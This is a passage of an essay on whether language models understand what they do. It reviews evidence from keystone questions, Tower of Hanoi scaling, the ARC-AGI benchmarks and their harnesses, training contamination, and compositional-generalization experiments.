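Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few well-chosen questions, which they call *keystone* questions, are enough to test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, hardly anyone who misunderstands the ABAB rhyme scheme will define it perfectly. If models misunderstand things in ways that people never do, a model could pass the exam without understanding the subject, and researchers would have to reconsider many benchmarks.

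Of these tests, this one bears most directly on the map-and-territory objection. Definitions are descriptions, and a system that had learned only how people describe things should be good at repeating them. The students Browning and LeCun describe, who know the jargon but can't use it, have the same problem. But people also sometimes state a rule and then break it. Many chess beginners can explain what a fork is and walk into one on the next move. A fair comparison would count how often people misapply a concept after defining it correctly.

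Rhyme may also be unusually hard for a network that has learned words from their spelling and never heard them. "Cough" and "though" look alike but don't rhyme. A failure with rhyme could come from missing information about sounds, which would be a real but narrow limit of learning from text. Failures with concepts that don't depend on sound would be stronger evidence of a general gap between defining a concept and applying it. As with the kiwis, no one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models.

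### Longer versions of the same puzzle

Another way to alter a problem is to make it longer while keeping the method the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, but *n* discs require at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

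Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles like this to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to about zero. The paper presented this as evidence that the models couldn't follow a general procedure reliably, since a procedure that works for five discs also works for ten.

In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen blamed the test. Models can write only a limited number of tokens, too few to list every move for a large stack. At ten tokens per move, 15 discs need more than 300,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six pairs of people can't cross in a boat that holds three without breaking the puzzle's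 rules, yet models' failures to solve it still counted against them.

The complaint about impossible puzzles is correct, and those results should not count. The argument about length works for 15 discs but less well for ten, where the moves alone would need only about 10,000 tokens. Occasional errors could explain much of the remaining failures. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 127 moves for seven discs right 88% of the time, but all 1,023 moves for ten discs only 36% of the time. With 15 discs it would almost never succeed. Scores would collapse like this even if the model used the right method throughout. A person writing out 1,023 moves would probably make a mistake too.

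The paper gives stronger evidence about reliability than about understanding. The collapse matters to anyone who needs a system to carry out a thousand steps without supervision, whatever its cause. But a model that can write a correct program for any number of discs has produced the general procedure, and only the most demanding account of understanding would also require it to write out every move.

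### Better methods or wider coverage

GPT-5.4's results with scrambled alphabets make it hard to attribute the older models' failures to learning from text, since newer models still learn mostly from text. But the results don't show how the models improved, because a smaller drop in performance could have several causes.

The model may have learned a more general method, or it may have had more training on the altered task, since papers on these tests are online and developers can generate millions of similar problems. Older models may also have had the general method already, with newer ones better at using it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for judging whether an argument is valid, but that knowledge about the world can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable. Such a model could improve just by suppressing this interference.

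Researchers can partly separate these explanations by choosing the alterations well. There are about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> ways to order 26 letters, so no model could have read more than a tiny fraction of them. If Long and colleagues had used a new alphabet for every puzzle and GPT-5.4 had still scored 97%, familiarity with a particular order could not have explained its success. Higher scores on more common tasks are another sign of coverage, as when GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9. If newer models improved equally in common and rare bases, that would be evidence that they use a general method.

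Looking inside the network would help as well. Millière and Buckner describe a small network that learned to trace variables through short programs, working out, for instance, that *b* is 3 if *a* is 3 and *b* equals *a*. Early in training it relied on shortcuts tied to particular contents. With further training, as in grokking, it replaced them with a more general mechanism that passes values along the chain whatever the variables' names and values are. The researchers confirmed this by altering the network's internal activity. Nobody has shown that a large commercial model solves scrambled alphabets in a comparable way.

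So wider coverage and better understanding can go together. A pupil who practises addition in bases 8, 9 and 11 will do better in all three. Her teacher won't conclude from this that she has only memorized more sums, but will test her in a base she hasn't practised, such as base 7.

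## Tests that pose unfamiliar tasks

A model can add in base 9 using most of the procedure for adding in base 10, so a task whose rule it has to work out is a harder test. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a test of this kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Later versions of the test are now the best-known attempts to measure how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks.

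### Skill and learning

Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has played 200 games and the other 20,000. A match between them wouldn't reveal any difference, yet the first is much better at learning chess. Chollet defines intelligence as this kind of efficiency over a range of tasks. At the centre of his mathematical definition is a ratio, roughly

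$$\frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is how far the tasks differ from what the system has practised. Priors are what the system had before it started practising, and experience is the information it got from practice. The same test score therefore indicates less intelligence if the system practised more. A program that beats everyone at Go after millions of games has great skill but may have little intelligence in this sense. Wu cites this distinction between skill and intelligence as a predecessor of the one between using a map and making one.

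Chollet's definition is of intelligence, not understanding. A retired chemist who has become slow to learn anything new may still understand chemistry very well. Similarly, a model that failed Chollet's test might still understand things it had already learned. Success is more informative than failure, because a system that works out an unfamiliar rule and uses it correctly has at least the kind of ability that ability-based accounts of understanding require.

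### Coloured grids

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns input into output and apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. Solvers need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry.

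Language models usually receive the grids as digits, one for each colour. Here is a small invented puzzle in that form, where 0 is the background:

```
          Example 1    Example 2    Test

Input     3 3 0 0      6 0 0 0      0 4 0 0
          3 0 0 5      0 0 0 2      0 0 0 0
          0 0 0 0      0 0 0 2      8 8 8 0

Output    3 3 0 0      0 0 0 0
          3 0 0 0      0 0 0 2         ?
          0 0 0 0      0 0 0 2
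```

In the first example, the shape made of 3s stays and the 5 disappears. The rule might be to keep the shape on the left, the one at the top, the one with colour 3 or the larger one. In the second example, the 2s stay, although they are at the bottom right and have a different colour, so only the rule of keeping the larger shape fits both examples. The answer to the test is therefore to delete the 4 and keep the three 8s.

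Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't solve one by remembering the answer to another. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles in the original test, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, whose rules often have several steps. People spend about five minutes on each of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation says that people can solve all of them, meaning that at least two of the two to ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, but a typical person would miss some.

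### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things.

The foundation's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how the designers tried to keep the games new. They left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys. They also considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Of the 135 games, 110 are secret, and the designers deliberately made these unlike the 25 public ones.

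The score depends on how many actions a system takes. For each level it completes, it gets

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the number taken by a fairly good human player. Twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more, and systems get limited credit for being faster than people.

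The leading models scored at most 0.5% at the launch, which is too low for slow play alone to explain. The testers stop a system after about five times the human number of actions, so one that barely finished every level before the cutoff would still score around 4%. The models must therefore have failed to finish most levels. People had done much better, though "solvable by humans" again meant only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

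### The scores

Progress on the first test was slow and then sudden. Chollet, whom Willison (2024) quotes, said that scores on ARC-AGI-1 went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, scored 75.7%. The o3 that OpenAI released the next spring was a different version, and Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that it scored only 3% on the new puzzles. The later scores here come mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*:

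| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
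| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz gives the standard figure for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, puts it at 81.2%. The 97.7% figure presumably comes from an adapted setup like OpenAI's.

These games are better evidence against the map-and-territory objection than the mathematical proofs of 2026. Sutton exempted mathematics from his version of the objection, but a player has to learn a game's rules by acting and watching what happens. The rules of the secret games were also unpublished, so a model could hardly have been repeating what people say about them.

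ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the September model played. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a character's position, empty hands and direction. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them. When the testers also let it run code, it wrote programs for particular games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Together, these programs amount to a world model in LeCun's sense, and Astra used them to plan.

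Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic world models, and he found these notes "*extraordinarily* vindicating". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize agrees that the games are narrow. They have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike running a boiler with a gauge that is sometimes wrong.

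### Memory between moves

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 30 points because the model was run with different surrounding software, which developers call a harness. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward the notes it writes in its replies but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The adapted harness keeps that reasoning and compresses the record when it gets long.

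OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with the same two features. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with the features on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if developers hadn't made them for the test and every customer could use them. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test.

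That is a sensible place to draw the line. A person who forgot her reasons after every move would play badly too, and her failure would be little evidence about whether she could work out the rules. The adapter contains no information about the games, so using it doesn't give away any answers. The September version of Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, and 62.7% without it at the highest. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures came from different setups. On the standard setup, the improvement from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

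Other harnesses contribute more of the solution. One that researchers designed after studying three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on yet another game. The strategy its designers built in evidently suited some games and not others. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that made models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and plan with it. The models found the rules of each game, but they used a method people had given them, so a high score with this harness is evidence about the model and the harness together.

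### The cost of a game

The best September run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they completed it, so the model cost roughly twenty times as much per game as a successful tester. The score counts only actions in the game, so it doesn't reflect this cost, and a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

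This is defensible under Chollet's definition, because the ratio depends on how much experience a system needs, not how much electricity it uses. But computing can substitute for some experience. The 2024 preview of o3 raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5% on the same puzzles by using 172 times as much computing.

High cost no longer explains the results on ARC-AGI-2. The contest limits entrants to modest hardware without internet access. Its best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the hidden puzzles, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another 2026 entry, built on a freely available language model, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, this entry kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. Its developers did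 not train it on the test games. Frieder credits the scores to many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

### Practice on similar puzzles

The most serious reason to doubt that ARC scores measure learning is that models may have practised on ARC material. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only digits and never mentioned ARC. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's colour code. This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though knowing the colour code doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

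Developers can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation believes something like this happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Under Chollet's ratio, this training counts as experience, so a given score implies less intelligence.

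Small networks can solve a good share of ARC puzzles without having been trained on any text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone for an hour and a half. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by late 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A language model's success on these puzzles therefore doesn't show that it learned the necessary concepts from text.

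The secret games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to practise for, but developers could train models on other puzzle games. A private test called Witness, by Guanghan Ning, gives some evidence that such training matters. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt, who helped to create ARC-AGI-3, replied that it doesn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations. Even if Opus 5 did benefit from training on similar games, that wouldn't show it had memorized the new ones, since people also get better at new puzzle games by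 playing others.

### The intended rule

Even on a new puzzle, a model might get the right answer from the wrong rule. In the invented puzzle above, the examples also fit the rule "keep the shape with the lower digit" (3 is lower than 5, and 2 is lower than 6). A model that used this rule would keep the 4 in the test and get it wrong. But if the large shape had been made of 4s and the single cell had been an 8, the wrong rule would have given the right answer. A designer looking at colours would be unlikely to think of a rule about digits, and so might forget to exclude it.

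In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested models on ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy grid puzzles about concepts such as "inside" and "outside". They asked the models to state the rule as well as give the output. When the grids came as text, some models gave as many correct outputs as people did, but their stated rules relied more often than people's on superficial features instead of the intended concept. When the grids came as pictures, the models' outputs were much worse, but many of their stated rules still captured the concept. Judging the models only by the accuracy of their outputs would therefore overestimate their abstract reasoning with text and underestimate it with pictures.

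This is a good reason not to equate a score with understanding the concept, although the models date from 2025 and the rule a model states may differ from the one it uses. Later levels in ARC-AGI-3 combine what a player learned in earlier ones, so a rule that fits by accident is more likely to fail there. Astra's near-perfect scores would be hard to explain if it had mostly relied on such rules.

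### New combinations of known words

Some researchers train small networks on data they control, so they can leave out one kind of example and know that it is new to the network.

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks on unfamiliar combinations of simple commands. The networks learned to translate "walk twice" into two walking actions and "run left" into a turn and a run. They did almost perfectly on new commands chosen at random. But when the only example of "jump" in training was the word by itself, they almost always failed at "jump twice", even though they had mastered "walk twice" and "run twice". A person who learns a new verb can usually combine it with "twice" immediately.

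Those networks were of an older design than today's language models. Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the standard design now, are nearly perfect at putting a known word into a familiar grammatical structure but do far worse with new structures. For instance, transformers trained on sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" described only the object of a sentence failed almost completely when such a phrase described the subject. Later researchers found that the failures were partly due to something unrelated to grammar, the notation in which the networks had to write their answers. The networks improved significantly when the researchers changed the training data without changing its meaning.

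In 2023 Lake and Baroni changed the training instead. They gave a transformer a long series of invented mini-languages, each with its own words and rules, and it had to work out each language from a few examples. If "dax" means a red dot, "wif" a green dot and "dax fep" three red dots, then "wif fep" should mean three green dots. After this training, the transformer did as well as people on languages it had not seen and made similar mistakes.

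Critics reply that the network is still brittle because it fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned, its performance depends on which arbitrary label goes with which meaning, and it can't handle more repetitions than its training included. A person who understood "fep" would have no trouble with a word meaning "five times". This is a fair objection to the claim that the network learned fully general rules. But people's answers weren't perfectly systematic either, so the network may still be a good model of them. The result also shows that an apparent limit of neural networks can depend heavily on what they are trained on.

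### Step-by-step reasoning as a "mirage"

Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues applied the same approach to written reasoning in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained small networks from scratch to transform short strings of letters and write out the intermediate steps. One operation shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another changes the order of the letters. The first turns LAMP into YNZC, and moving the first letter to the end then gives NZCY.

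The networks did almost perfectly on combinations of operations included in their training and very badly on some new ones. They also failed when the strings were longer or shorter than those in training, and sometimes added or dropped letters to match the training length. A little extra training on a new case usually fixed the problem. Zhao and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, because the networks reproduce patterns of reasoning without grasping the procedure.

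The experiment shows that written steps don't guarantee a general method, but it is much weaker evidence about large language models. A small network trained on only a few combinations can perform perfectly in training by learning each one as a separate task, so training doesn't require it to learn operations that it can recombine. A large model has been trained on thousands of procedures in programs, textbooks and puzzles, and separate tricks for all of them would take up far more of its capacity than a set of reusable operations. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network shows how variety in training can change what a network learns.

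Researchers have also found some reusable mechanisms inside larger models. Millière and Buckner describe language models that attach a kind of tag to each thing in a text and to its properties. In "the ball is red and the box is blue", matching tags link "red" to the ball. Handling new combinations requires a mechanism that, like this one, doesn't depend on which objects or colours the text mentions.

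A sceptic can answer that large models have the same weakness, but fewer problems fall outside their wider training distribution. The small experiments can't refute this. Results on the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 count against it, but only to the extent that the models hadn't practised on similar games, which outsiders can't check. A better test would be to train a large model on fully published data that excludes one kind of combination, and see whether the model can produce it.
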